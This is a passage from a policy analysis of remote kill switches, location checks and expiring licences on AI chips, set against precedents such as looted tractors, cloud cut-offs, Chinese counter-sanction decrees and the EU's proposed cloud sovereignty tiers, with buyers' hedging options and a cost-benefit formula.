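The public largely welcomed the lock in Melitopol. Even Hackaday, a long-standing critic of Deere, approved of it. The New World's *Everyday Philosophy* columnist was pleased too, until he read Doctorow and began to imagine hackers switching off medical equipment. But neither was buying a tractor, and both were reacting to a single use against thieves, so their approval doesn't show whether farmers accept the same power over themselves.

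The Polish railways and many of Deye's customers did not know about the locks when they bought the products, so their purchases are not evidence that they accept such locks. Buyers of Japanese machine tools can know about the locks, and they continue to buy the tools. Some car buyers also accept a lock because they benefit from it. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) notes that devices for disabling cars allow risky borrowers to get loans that lenders might otherwise refuse.

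Supporters of chip switches propose a similar bargain. CNAS suggests that the US government promise chipmakers access to certain export markets if they add the security features it wants. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that many buyers in countries with a smuggling problem will want to be able to prove that they comply with their export licences. That is plausible for a Malaysian cloud company, which needs an American licence for advanced chips anyway under the rule of November 2026. A company in a country that can already import the chips freely would take on a new risk and get nothing in return.

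### How similar are AI chips?

A tractor works outdoors, often within reach of a mobile network, and its owner benefits from the connection. AI chips sit in a building whose operator controls what leaves the network, so a smuggler who expects a remote lock can disconnect them from the internet. The smuggler can still train models on them, because most of the traffic in training runs between the chips. The expiring licence that Petrie prefers would close this gap, but it would burden honest owners in a way that an anti-theft lock on a tractor doesn't.

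The people trying to break the lock would also be more capable and have far more to gain. The looters reportedly had to look for consultants, whereas a state could use its own laboratories. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating a lock. The haul from Melitopol was worth nearly $5 million, so it would have made sense to spend up to about $500,000 on the attempt. A thousand smuggled servers with Nvidia's B300 chips would be worth about $1 billion at the Chinese grey-market price, which would justify spending up to $100 million. A thousand servers is a realistic number, since Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, enough to fill 17,500 eight-chip servers.

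A state can also reuse what it learns. If the attack exploits a firmware flaw, it will probably work on every chip with the same version. If each chip needs separate laboratory work, the cost rises with the number of chips. Petrie's many small security blocks are meant to have this effect.

CNAS concedes that commercial versions of this technology are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It suggests starting with chips that show lasting signs of tampering, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari likewise proposes evidence of tampering as the standard, rather than unbreakable chips. This makes sense for a data centre in Malaysia, but not for one in China that American inspectors can't enter. A switch might therefore discourage a company from misusing chips that inspectors can still find, but do much less about chips that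 have reached a state laboratory.

Imperfect export controls can still be useful. If a lock delayed the use of smuggled chips by six months, or left a tenth of them broken, it would make smuggling less profitable. So the differences between chips and tractors don't show that chip switches would fail, but they do make success against looters poor evidence that the switches would work against China.

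### Can a switch deter if nobody knows whether it exists?

A remote lock may influence people before anyone has confirmed that it exists. An invader of Taiwan would have to consider that ASML's machines might stop working, even though the only evidence of a remote shutoff comes from anonymous sources. That doubt could matter if capturing the chip factories were a main aim of the invasion, but an invader with other reasons to attack, as Beijing has, might accept the loss.

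Suspicion of a kill switch in Nvidia's H20 also led the company to publish a denial in both English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. Nvidia thus lost some trust over an unconfirmed switch, without the United States gaining a reliable way to stop any chips.

The suspicion that chips could be remotely disabled does not seem to have deterred smugglers' customers. If buyers thought a server had a 20% chance of being locked on arrival and becoming worthless, they should be willing to pay about 20% less for it. But nearly a year after China's regulator raised the suspicion, B300 servers still sold in China for almost twice the American list price. The suspicion may have lowered the price, but scarcity clearly affected it more.

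### Publicised cut-offs and the selection problem

The cases leave little doubt that suppliers have cut off customers when politics changed. Russian companies, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Nayara and Anthropic's users all lost services after governments imposed sanctions or gave orders. But the known cases are not a representative sample, so they don't show that such cut-offs are common. Journalists report the cut-offs that happen and rarely write about a supplier who considered one and decided against it.

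Selective press coverage can make cut-offs seem much more common than they are. Suppose suppliers could have cut off a customer in 1,000 disputes and did so in 50. If the press reported 45 of those 50 cut-offs but only 10 of the other 950 disputes, readers would hear of 55 disputes, and the customer would have been cut off in 45 of them. That is a rate of 82%, compared with a true rate of 5%.

We know of some decisions not to disable equipment or services, but only because the customers were already in the news. Precision Farming Dealer's *Rethinking cloud connected machines in times of international conflict* pointed out that Western manufacturers could use updates to turn connected cars, tractors and aircraft in Russia into "useless lumps of steel". Deere's telemetry contract covered Russia, but no manufacturer seems to have done this across the country. Microsoft did not disable individual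 Russians' accounts, and the US government kept the International Criminal Court's email running when it sanctioned the whole court.

The selection of reported cases can also make suppliers look less powerful than they are, because when a threat works, the customer gives way and there is no cut-off to report. A company that drops a Chinese client after a call from an American official will not appear in any list of cases. The published record may therefore overstate how often suppliers act while understating how often customers change their behaviour out of fear.

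Past restraint is not a reliable guide to the future either. Drezner (2020) observes in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that the longer a powerful state leaves a network alone, the safer others feel joining it. As they come to depend on it, the state has more to gain from exploiting it later. A buyer's risk is also better estimated from how often suppliers cut off similar customers than from how often they cut off customers in general. A refinery half-owned by a Russian oil company runs a much higher risk than a Danish hospital. Even a 1% annual risk adds up to about 4% over four years.

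### Would a switch make cut-offs faster and wider?

A remote lock would not speed up the shutoff of rented chips, but for chips that customers own, it could do in a day what withdrawing support would take years to do.

A switch could also affect more people than its holder intends. When Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, it disabled its models for everyone. An authority that knew only the chips' serial numbers would have a similar problem if it wanted to stop one Chinese company's work in a data centre with 50 other tenants.

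Supporters expect the opposite effect. CNAS argues that controls on the chips themselves could replace broad export bans with restrictions on particular users. This would help companies that can't buy chips today because of their neighbours' behaviour. The same publication adds that governments could make the features compulsory without using them immediately, then respond quickly to new threats later. That flexibility is useful to a government, but opponents fear it because a buyer who accepts a lock against smuggling can't know what a future government will use it for.

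### Would buyers stay away?

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decode them with keys it kept. Researchers found serious flaws, few private customers wanted the chip, and the government gave up the plan within a few years. But those customers could easily choose encryption without a back door, while buyers who want the fastest AI chips have far fewer alternatives.

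Buyers with few alternatives often stay with a supplier they distrust. Most Russian companies kept using Microsoft's products well after it stopped new sales. Chinese laboratories still want Nvidia's chips, despite their own regulator's suspicions. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. (The claim appears in Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.)

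Nvidia is now testing what its customers will tolerate by making location reports compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* called this a major policy shift for chief executive Jensen Huang, who has long argued that export curbs hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. If the new customers of those cloud companies turn to other chips over the next year or two, that will be some evidence for his view, though imperfect, because buyers may well tolerate a location report and still refuse a lock.

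Nvidia's argument that buyers will leave also deserves some suspicion, because the company would lose money from almost any new restriction. But its distinction between a lock the user controls and one the user doesn't is sound. Phones are a weak precedent for customers' acceptance of compulsory chip licences, because a phone owner can turn off the feature that finds a lost phone, while a chip owner could not opt out of the licence.

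### Who answers for the harm when a device stops?

Buyers might be less worried if they could claim compensation for a wrongful shutdown. Crootof studies "remote interference", in which a company alters or deactivates a physical device through a network update. Her examples include lenders disabling cars that were idling at an intersection. She found that American law gives the victims little protection.

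Suppose that an authority mistakenly lets the permits for a hospital's AI servers expire. The software that checks scans stops working, and an overworked radiologist misses a tumour. Three obstacles that Crootof, in *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, describes would probably stand in the way of a claim against the supplier:

- The contract may allow the supplier to stop the device and limit its liability for the consequences. American courts treat limits on liability for injuries from consumer goods as unfair, but a hospital buying servers is not a consumer.
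- If the contract doesn't settle the matter, the injured person has to show that the supplier broke a duty, and it is unclear what duties a supplier has after the sale.
- The supplier can say that somebody else caused the injury. In the car example, the direct cause is the other driver who hits the victim. Here, it would be the radiologist.

If a government ordered the shutdown, the supplier could also argue that it had to obey the law. The hospital would then have to bring its claim against that government, which might be a foreign one that the hospital's own courts can't easily reach.

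Crootof proposes an implied warranty of reasonable interference, a promise in every sale not to interfere with the device unreasonably, regardless of the contract's terms. She would also let victims treat a dangerous form of interference as a product defect, and give companies stronger duties of loyalty to their users. Her *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* argues that judges and legislators have often adapted liability law to new technology. Her proposals concern household devices. A large cloud company can negotiate its own terms with Nvidia, though the small firms that rent from it usually can't negotiate theirs.

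Liability affects how readily the holder of a kill switch would use it. Suppliers already cut off too much because they fear prosecution, and a company that owes nothing when it stops a chip by mistake has little reason to hold back.

### When does control of a hub become power?

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, offer a theory of when a government can use other countries' dependence against them. They describe the world economy as a set of networks that businesses built for efficiency. New members tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. One hub is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. It connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that wants to leave SWIFT has to persuade the others to leave too.

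A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use these powers, a state with a hub on its territory also needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give it orders. In their account, the United States could obtain data from American internet companies but had no institutions that could order those companies to cut other states off the internet. In banking, it could both obtain data and cut states off, provided its allies agreed.

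For AI chips, the United States largely meets these conditions. Nvidia is an American company, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already decides which customers need a licence. The MATCH Act would extend American authority to the Dutch company ASML. Fleet Intelligence adds some of the panopticon effect without the chokepoint, much as the internet did in 2019.

The chokepoint affects new supplies and rented computing. The BIS rule of November 2026 covers data centres that provide companies from China or other restricted countries with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator that already provides this much and fails to get a licence faces restrictions on future exports. The United States is threatening to withhold new chips, not sending commands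 to the ones the operator already has, and a cloud company that hopes to grow will take that threat seriously.

Such rules could reach a substantial part of Chinese AI. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If operators abroad obeyed the rules, the United States could cut off much of that capacity without kill switches in the chips.

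### What a switch would add

SWIFT is a hub because banks need it for every message. A chip does not need Nvidia to run once a customer has bought it, so Nvidia's position gives the United States little power over chips already in use. With an expiring licence, each chip would need a regular message from the licensing authority to keep working, and the authority would become a hub that no owner could avoid.

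The redundancy argument therefore holds for rented chips, where a switch would add almost nothing, but not for owned ones. It also leaves out timing. BIS says export controls have degraded Russia's weapons "over time" and forced its army to rely on contraband chips and poorer imports. Even if BIS is right about its own policy, such pressure takes years and gives the target time to adapt. An instant stop could matter a great deal in a three-week military crisis, while a missing driver update might hardly matter. Over a ten-year technological race, access to new chips would probably matter more than a switch in the old ones.

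Drezner raises a different objection. A state that controls a hub can impose sanctions without many partners, so it will do so more often, but its targets are no more likely to give in. When he wrote in 2020, American financial sanctions had not won concessions from Iran or Venezuela, though the threat of punishing third parties had worked on European allies. Targets also prepare for future sanctions. By withholding rare-earth metals from Japan in 2010, China weakened its long-term ability to do so again.

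This objection is strong if the aim is to change a government's policy, but weaker if the aim is to deny a rival computing power, because a chip that doesn't run trains no models whether or not Beijing makes concessions. Drezner also acknowledges that rivals struggle to build competing networks, and that technologies with huge fixed costs are harder to displace. Advanced chips are a good example. Buyers who resent American control may need many years to escape it, but each use gives them another reason to start. On Drezner's evidence, a chip switch would probably bring more concessions from a cloud company in a friendly country than from the Chinese government.

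### The premises compared

| Premise or conclusion | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote disabling has stopped misuse | Supported, on thin evidence | The looted harvesters reportedly would not start; nobody has counted the diversions that locks on machine tools prevented |
| 2. Customers kept buying products that others could disable | Weakened | Many did not know about the lock; others got credit or an export licence in return |
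| 3. AI chips are similar in the ways that matter | Weakened | Smugglers hide the misuse, chips can run offline, and a state can spend far more on a bypass |
| 4. A switch can enforce export controls | Untested | No AI chip has one; it might work better in third countries than in China |
| 5. Suppliers have cut off customers when politics changed | Supported | Several well-documented cases, which do not show how often it happens |
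| 6. A switch would make cut-offs faster and wider | Untested | Likely for owned chips; no faster for rented ones |
| 7. Buyers will avoid chips with a switch | Untested | Buyers with few alternatives have stayed with suppliers they distrust |
| 8. Buyers already depend on suppliers | Supported | They need new chips, spare parts and, if they rent, daily access |
| 9. Governments can turn this into pressure | Supported for denying computing power, weakened for changing policy | BIS can threaten future supplies; sanctions often fail to win concessions |
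| 10. A switch would add little | Weakened | True for rented chips, but a switch could stop owned chips that now keep running |

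## What buyers of AI computing power can do, and what they have done

A buyer of AI computing power cannot stop a government from ordering a cut-off, but it can limit what it would lose. A company that rents a hosted AI model may lose access within hours, while one with chips in its own building could keep operating for years with what it already has.

### Four kinds of buyer

A hospital that wants an AI system to draft letters to patients could rent a model that runs on the developer's servers, or rent chips in a foreign-owned cloud and run its own model there. It could also buy American-designed chips and install them in its basement. A hospital in China could buy chips from Huawei instead.

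| Buyer | Exposed today to | Exposed in future, if someone builds it in, to | Who could trigger the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a hosted model | Service cut-off | Locks on the chips that run the model | The developer, the cloud company that resells the model, or a government with power over either |
| Rents chips in a foreign-owned cloud | Service cut-off | Locks on the cloud company's chips | The cloud company or a government with power over it |
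| Owns US-designed chips at home | Support withdrawal | Remote lock, location lock, expiring licence | The chip designer, the server maker or the US government |
| Buys domestic chips | Support withdrawal | The same locks, in domestic hands | The domestic chipmaker or the home government; foreign governments can hold back the tools for making more chips |

Unlike a hospital that rents a model, one that rents chips can move its own model to another cloud, as long as it keeps a copy of its files elsewhere. An owner of American-designed chips mainly has to worry about getting replacement parts and being able to buy more chips when it wants to expand.

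Buying domestic chips moves the dependence on foreign suppliers further up the supply chain. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on Dutch machines that SMIC's engineers can't fully maintain on their own. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling it to China, then lifted the restriction in early July. Neither kind of pressure stops chips already in use, but either can delay new ones. Outside the United States and China, hardly any buyer has a domestic alternative to Nvidia's best chips. A European hospital that bought from Huawei would depend on the goodwill of the Chinese government instead of the US government.

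### Testing before relying: the buses in Oslo

Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, wanted to know whether the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could stop its buses. In 2025 Ruter took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a mine, where the rock blocked other signals, and examined what the buses sent and received.

According to the results Ruter published that autumn, Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnosis. It could also reach the system that controls the battery and power supply, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but couldn't drive it remotely. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

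The test showed what Yutong could do, but Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had ever done it or meant to. Yutong replied that it obeyed the law wherever its buses ran and used the data for maintenance. Ruter also learned that it could isolate the bus and still run it, because the bus had few connections to the outside. It planned stricter requirements for future purchases, and a system to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus.

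A buyer of AI servers could run similar tests on one rack before paying for a hundred. It could run the rack offline on ordinary work for a few months, record everything the servers try to send, and set their clocks forward by several years. This last test would probably have exposed the date that stopped one of the Polish trains. A customer that only rents a model can block access to it for a day and see which departments stop working.

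Such a test can confirm a remote connection, but it can't rule out a dormant function in Nvidia's closed firmware that would activate only on a command nobody sent during the test.

### China: fewer purchases, and penalties for suppliers

China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would let the company sell the chip in China again. Between those dates, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave buyers a clear warning about dependence when he said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

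In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

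Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The fall doesn't measure how much Chinese buyers feared a kill switch, because the US government had blocked the chip in April and the Chinese government wanted customers for Huawei whether or not the H20 had a backdoor. Chinese laboratories kept looking for Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese government could be more cautious than the companies because it wasn't trying to release a competitive model.

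Beijing then targeted suppliers with two sets of rules, published in April 2026 and effective immediately. Neither mentions AI chips, but both are broad enough to cover them.

Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026) announced the first, known as Decree 834. Article 15 lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that "disrupt normal transactions" with Chinese customers and so threaten the country's supply chains, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026). The authorities can then restrict the company's trade and investment in China and refuse entry to its staff. Article 10 also directs officials to organise physical stockpiles in key sectors.

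The second, Decree 835, deals with foreign laws that reach into China. The official text, Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), lets the authorities declare a foreign measure improper and forbids any organisation or individual to implement such measures or help implement them. Companies that take part may be placed on a "malicious entity list", the term used in Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* translates this as the "Unreliable Entity List", which is the name of an older Chinese blacklist. Under Article 14, customers who are harmed can sue for compensation in Chinese courts.

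After the decree appeared, China's commerce ministry issued its first order forbidding compliance with certain US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

If Nvidia refused replacement parts to a Chinese customer because of an American rule that Beijing had declared improper, the customer could sue. A Chinese court could award it money from Nvidia's assets in China, but couldn't make anyone in California or Taiwan ship the parts. Such a declaration therefore works mainly as a deterrent, because the supplier has to fear the Chinese government as well as the American one. A similar deterrent may have helped Nayara in Delhi.

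How well Decree 835 deters a supplier depends on what the supplier would lose. Nvidia now sells few AI chips in China, so Beijing has less to threaten it with. ASML, which still sells a lot there, would be in a much worse position if American law forbade it to service a machine and Chinese law punished it for refusing. The decree allows exemptions, but only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for them. That probably includes a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary, but not its headquarters.

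Decree 834 could also obstruct location checks. Article 13 lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese rules when collecting information about supply chains in China. This might well cover an American inspector counting chips in a Shanghai data centre, and it might also cover software that reports the chips' location to Nvidia.

### The EU's four levels of protection

The European Commission wants public bodies to buy cloud services that foreign governments can't easily interrupt. It proposed this in the *Cloud and AI Development Act* on 3 June 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic suspended its two best models. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* says the suspension did more to advance the Commission's goal than any policy paper could have.

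Three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said she wanted to ensure "no one has the possibility of activating a 'kill switch'", as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

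The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

| Level | Can a foreign company control the provider? | Protection against a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, if the provider has an establishment, its equipment and the data in the EU | No specific protection against foreign orders |
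| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | The provider must prevent foreign disruption, block remote features that could disrupt its systems, and have a migration plan for foreign software |
| 3 | Only if the Commission makes an exception for providers from that country | As at level 2, and the staff must be EU citizens |
| 4 | No | The provider must also show that no foreign country or company controls the development of its software |

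Level 1 would be the minimum for public bodies. Mondaq estimates, using the Commission's assumptions, that about 70% of existing public-sector work is at this level. An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt can meet the Level 1 criteria, but a US government order could still force it to close an account there.

Level 2 is more ambitious and would require a foreign-owned provider to show that its owner can't make it comply with foreign sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. An ordinary subsidiary of Microsoft or Amazon probably couldn't show this, because its parent has to obey American law. One possible solution is for a European company to run the American software. The French companies Orange and Capgemini set up a joint venture, Bleu, to do this with Microsoft's products. If the US government intervened, Bleu could keep its servers running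 but might lose Microsoft's updates. Its customers would then lose support gradually instead of losing their service in a day.

The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4, according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. That suggests roughly three in ten would fall under levels 2 and 3, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

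The criteria cover software but explicitly exclude hardware, so a switch in the circuits of an AI chip would not count against a provider, even at level 4. A lock delivered in a driver update probably would, because EU law defines software as computer code. Under the same definition, a strict auditor might refuse level 4 to any cloud that uses Nvidia chips, because Nvidia, an American company, controls the development of their drivers and firmware. Public bodies could then use the act's exceptions, which apply when no suitable service exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

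The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act will not protect anyone soon. Negotiators hope to adopt it in late 2027. Governments would then have a year to assess their risks and up to another year to move to a safer service, so some migrations might not finish until late 2029. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026, updated in November) notes that several European organisations support the proposal, and that those that consider it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

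Irion and Warso (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. One reason is that the higher levels apply only to activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order". If the 70% estimate is right, this criticism is fair, since most public contracts would remain open to the companies that hold them now.

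Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026) presents a different objection from the legal scholar Andrii Paziuk, who argues that the act treats a public body mainly as a buyer of approved services, although the body must also still be able to do its job. A tax office might buy a level 3 service and still not know how to collect taxes if that service failed. The provider is responsible for the act's migration plans, which give little indication of whether the office has ever practised using them.

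### What Microsoft has promised European governments

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would fight any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe by every legal means, including in court. He said Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It would also arrange for European partners to take over the operations if necessary, and keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland that the partners would have a legal right to use.

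Microsoft's promise to contest an order by suing its own government gives customers some protection. The company can't quietly comply, and a court might suspend the order while it considers the case. But Microsoft didn't promise to disobey an order. If it lost, or if the court declined to suspend the order, it could close the accounts without breaking its promise.

Microsoft's promise covers an order to stop operating in Europe, which is less likely than the kinds of cut-off that have already happened. The sanctions that led to Karim Khan losing his email applied to him alone. A government that wants protection against that kind of cut-off needs a contract that covers individual users, and Microsoft's lawyers will probably resist it.

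The copies in Switzerland would be most useful for software that European partners already run. Using them to replace Microsoft's whole cloud would be much harder, because the partners would also need enough servers and engineers and, for AI, the chips.

Some figures in this debate come from companies that compete with Microsoft. Proton, the Swiss email company that Khan moved to, published a survey in 2025 in which 74% of listed European companies relied on American technology for email. The figure may well be right, because public internet records often show which company handles an organisation's email, but it does not cover AI. A company that uses Microsoft for email may have its own AI chips or none.

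### Gulf and Indian buyers

The two largest AI companies in the Gulf have responded by aligning more closely with the United States. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, agreed to phase out the Chinese equipment it had used. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, with security commitments that the American and Emirati governments helped shape. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

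In effect, these buyers accept supervision in exchange for chips, as supporters of location checks intend. This bargain lowers the risk that Washington will cut them off for helping China, but makes a cut-off more damaging if relations worsen for another reason. Humain has also signed deals with AMD, Qualcomm and Groq. These protect it if Nvidia runs short of chips, but all four suppliers are American, so a single US rule could stop all four from supplying it.

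India has focused more on owning the equipment. In March 2024 the government approved a programme worth about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion, to expand the country's AI capacity. By late 2025 it offered Indian researchers and start-ups subsidised access to about 38,000 GPUs, which Indian companies run in Indian data centres. Customers of these data centres no longer have to fear that a foreign cloud company will close their accounts. But most of the chips are American designs, so the operators still depend on the United States for new ones.

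In October 2025 the Indian press reported that about 1.2 million central government employees had moved to email provided by Zoho, an Indian software company. Zoho had won the contract in 2023, so the government had evidently been worried about its data well before Nayara's trouble with Microsoft in the summer of 2025.

### What each remedy covers

Buyers have several ways to protect themselves, and each leaves some routes open.

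| Remedy | Helps against | Does not help against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running chips offline | Remote lock | Expiring licence, support withdrawal | Slow updates and extra staff |
| Spare chips and parts | Support withdrawal | Any lock that the spares also contain | Money tied up in ageing hardware |
| Several suppliers | Service cut-off, support withdrawal | An order that binds all of them | Duplicate contracts, engineering and testing |
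| Open-weight models | Cut-off of a hosted model | Loss of the chips that run them | Own or rented chips; often a weaker model |
| Notice clauses | A supplier's own decision to leave | Government orders that take effect at once | A higher price or a longer contract |
| Escrow of code or keys | Support withdrawal, expiring licence | A law that forbids the release or use of the material | Fees and regular tests |
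| Shared control of licence keys | Misuse of an expiring licence by one key holder | Every other route | Political negotiation; slower permits |

Running offline suits an owner with stable work, such as a laboratory that trains models on its own data. It suits a hospital less well, because hospitals have to exchange records with others and need security updates quickly. Ruter's idea of holding each update for inspection blocks an unexpected command without giving up the connection, but it requires someone competent to inspect the updates.

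Spare chips are expensive. At the failure rate that Meta reported, a customer who wanted to keep 10,000 chips running for four years without new supplies would need about 3,600 spares, or 450 eight-chip servers. At roughly $500,000 each, the American list price for servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, the spare servers would add about $225 million to the $625 million cost of the original 1,250. A real buyer might instead let the cluster shrink and stock only the parts that fail most often.

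Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Once a buyer has a copy, the developer can't take it back the way Anthropic had to take back Fable 5. The best open-weight models usually trail the best hosted ones, but a buyer can keep a tested copy in reserve and use a hosted model until it loses access. Testing is essential because instructions written for one model often work badly with another. The reserve model also needs chips to run on, and if the buyer rents them from the company that might close its account, it could lose both models at once.

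The cheapest precaution for anyone who rents is to keep a current copy of their data with another provider. A copy would have let Nayara's employees look up a contract, though it wouldn't have restored their email.

Notice clauses would have helped Russian customers in 2022, when suppliers mostly left by choice, but not Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A more useful clause might require the supplier to tell the customer immediately about any order it may lawfully disclose, keep the customer's data available for 90 days where the law permits, and cut off no more than the order demands. The last requirement is there because cautious suppliers tend to cut off too much.

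Contracts for business software often include an escrow clause, under which a neutral third party holds something the customer would need, such as source code, and hands it over if the supplier stops providing support. A leading AI developer is unlikely to agree to one for its best model, since a leak could not be undone. Even if it did agree, an export rule could forbid the third party to release the model.

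Shared control of keys matters only if chips with expiring licences ever reach the market. If each licence needed signatures from three of five keys, the American government and its allies could stop the chips only if they held at least three, because otherwise the other holders could keep the chips running. No allocation of keys can both protect the buyer from an American refusal and preserve an American veto. At most, sharing can give the deciding key to somebody both sides trust, and the parties would have to agree on who that is.

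### When is a hedge worth its price?

A buyer can compare the price of a precaution with the loss it might prevent. Let *p* be the probability of a cut-off in any one year, *T* the number of years the buyer will use the product, *L* the loss from a cut-off and *H* the total cost of the hedge. The probability of getting through all *T* years without a cut-off is (1 − p)^T, if the risk is the same each year and independent of the years before. If the hedge prevents the whole loss, it pays on average when

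(1 − (1 − p)^T) × L > H.

Two hypothetical buyers are each planning for four years. A city council rents chips from a foreign cloud provider and would lose €20 million if the provider closed its account. It can keep a second provider ready for €1 million. A bank would lose €50 million if its computing power were cut off, and could avoid this loss by buying a reserve cluster for €10 million.

| Annual probability of a cut-off | Chance of a cut-off within four years | Council: average loss avoided (hedge costs €1 million) | Bank: average loss avoided (hedge costs €10 million) |
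|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | €0.4 million | €1.0 million |
| 1% | 3.9% | €0.8 million | €2.0 million |
| 2% | 7.8% | €1.6 million | €3.9 million |
| 5% | 18.5% | €3.7 million | €9.3 million |
| 10% | 34.4% | €6.9 million | €17.2 million |

The council should buy its hedge if it thinks the annual risk is above about 1.3%. For the bank, the threshold is about 5.4%. When the risk is small, the threshold is approximately H / (T × L).

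The council's decision depends on whether the risk of a cut-off is 1% or 2% a year, and nobody can tell which it is. Someone who followed 100 similar councils for four years would expect about four cut-offs at the lower rate and about eight at the higher one, but either count could easily occur by chance at either rate. Cut-offs also tend to cluster. A single order can affect every customer at once, so 100 councils might go decades without a cut-off and then all lose their accounts on the same day.

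Buyers therefore do better to work out the threshold first and then ask whether the real risk could plausibly be higher. For a refinery half-owned by a Russian company, 5% a year would have been a low estimate even before the sanctions. A Danish hospital might find 5% absurdly high but have trouble ruling out 1%. By those estimates, even the bank's expensive kind of hedge would be worth buying for the refinery, while only the cheap kind would be worth considering for the hospital.

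The formula assumes that a hedge prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic. If the council's second provider prevented only half of the €20 million loss, the threshold would double to about 2.6%. An untested backup might prevent much less. But the formula also leaves out the benefits of having a second provider during an ordinary outage or when the first one raises its prices.

Preparing for a cutoff by a supplier sometimes saves enough money to be worthwhile even if the cutoff never happens. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs in 2025. The state estimates that the wider switch will save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million. If that is right, it can justify the switch without estimating the probability of a cutoff. A reserve of AI chips saves no licence fees,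 so its buyer still has to guess that probability.
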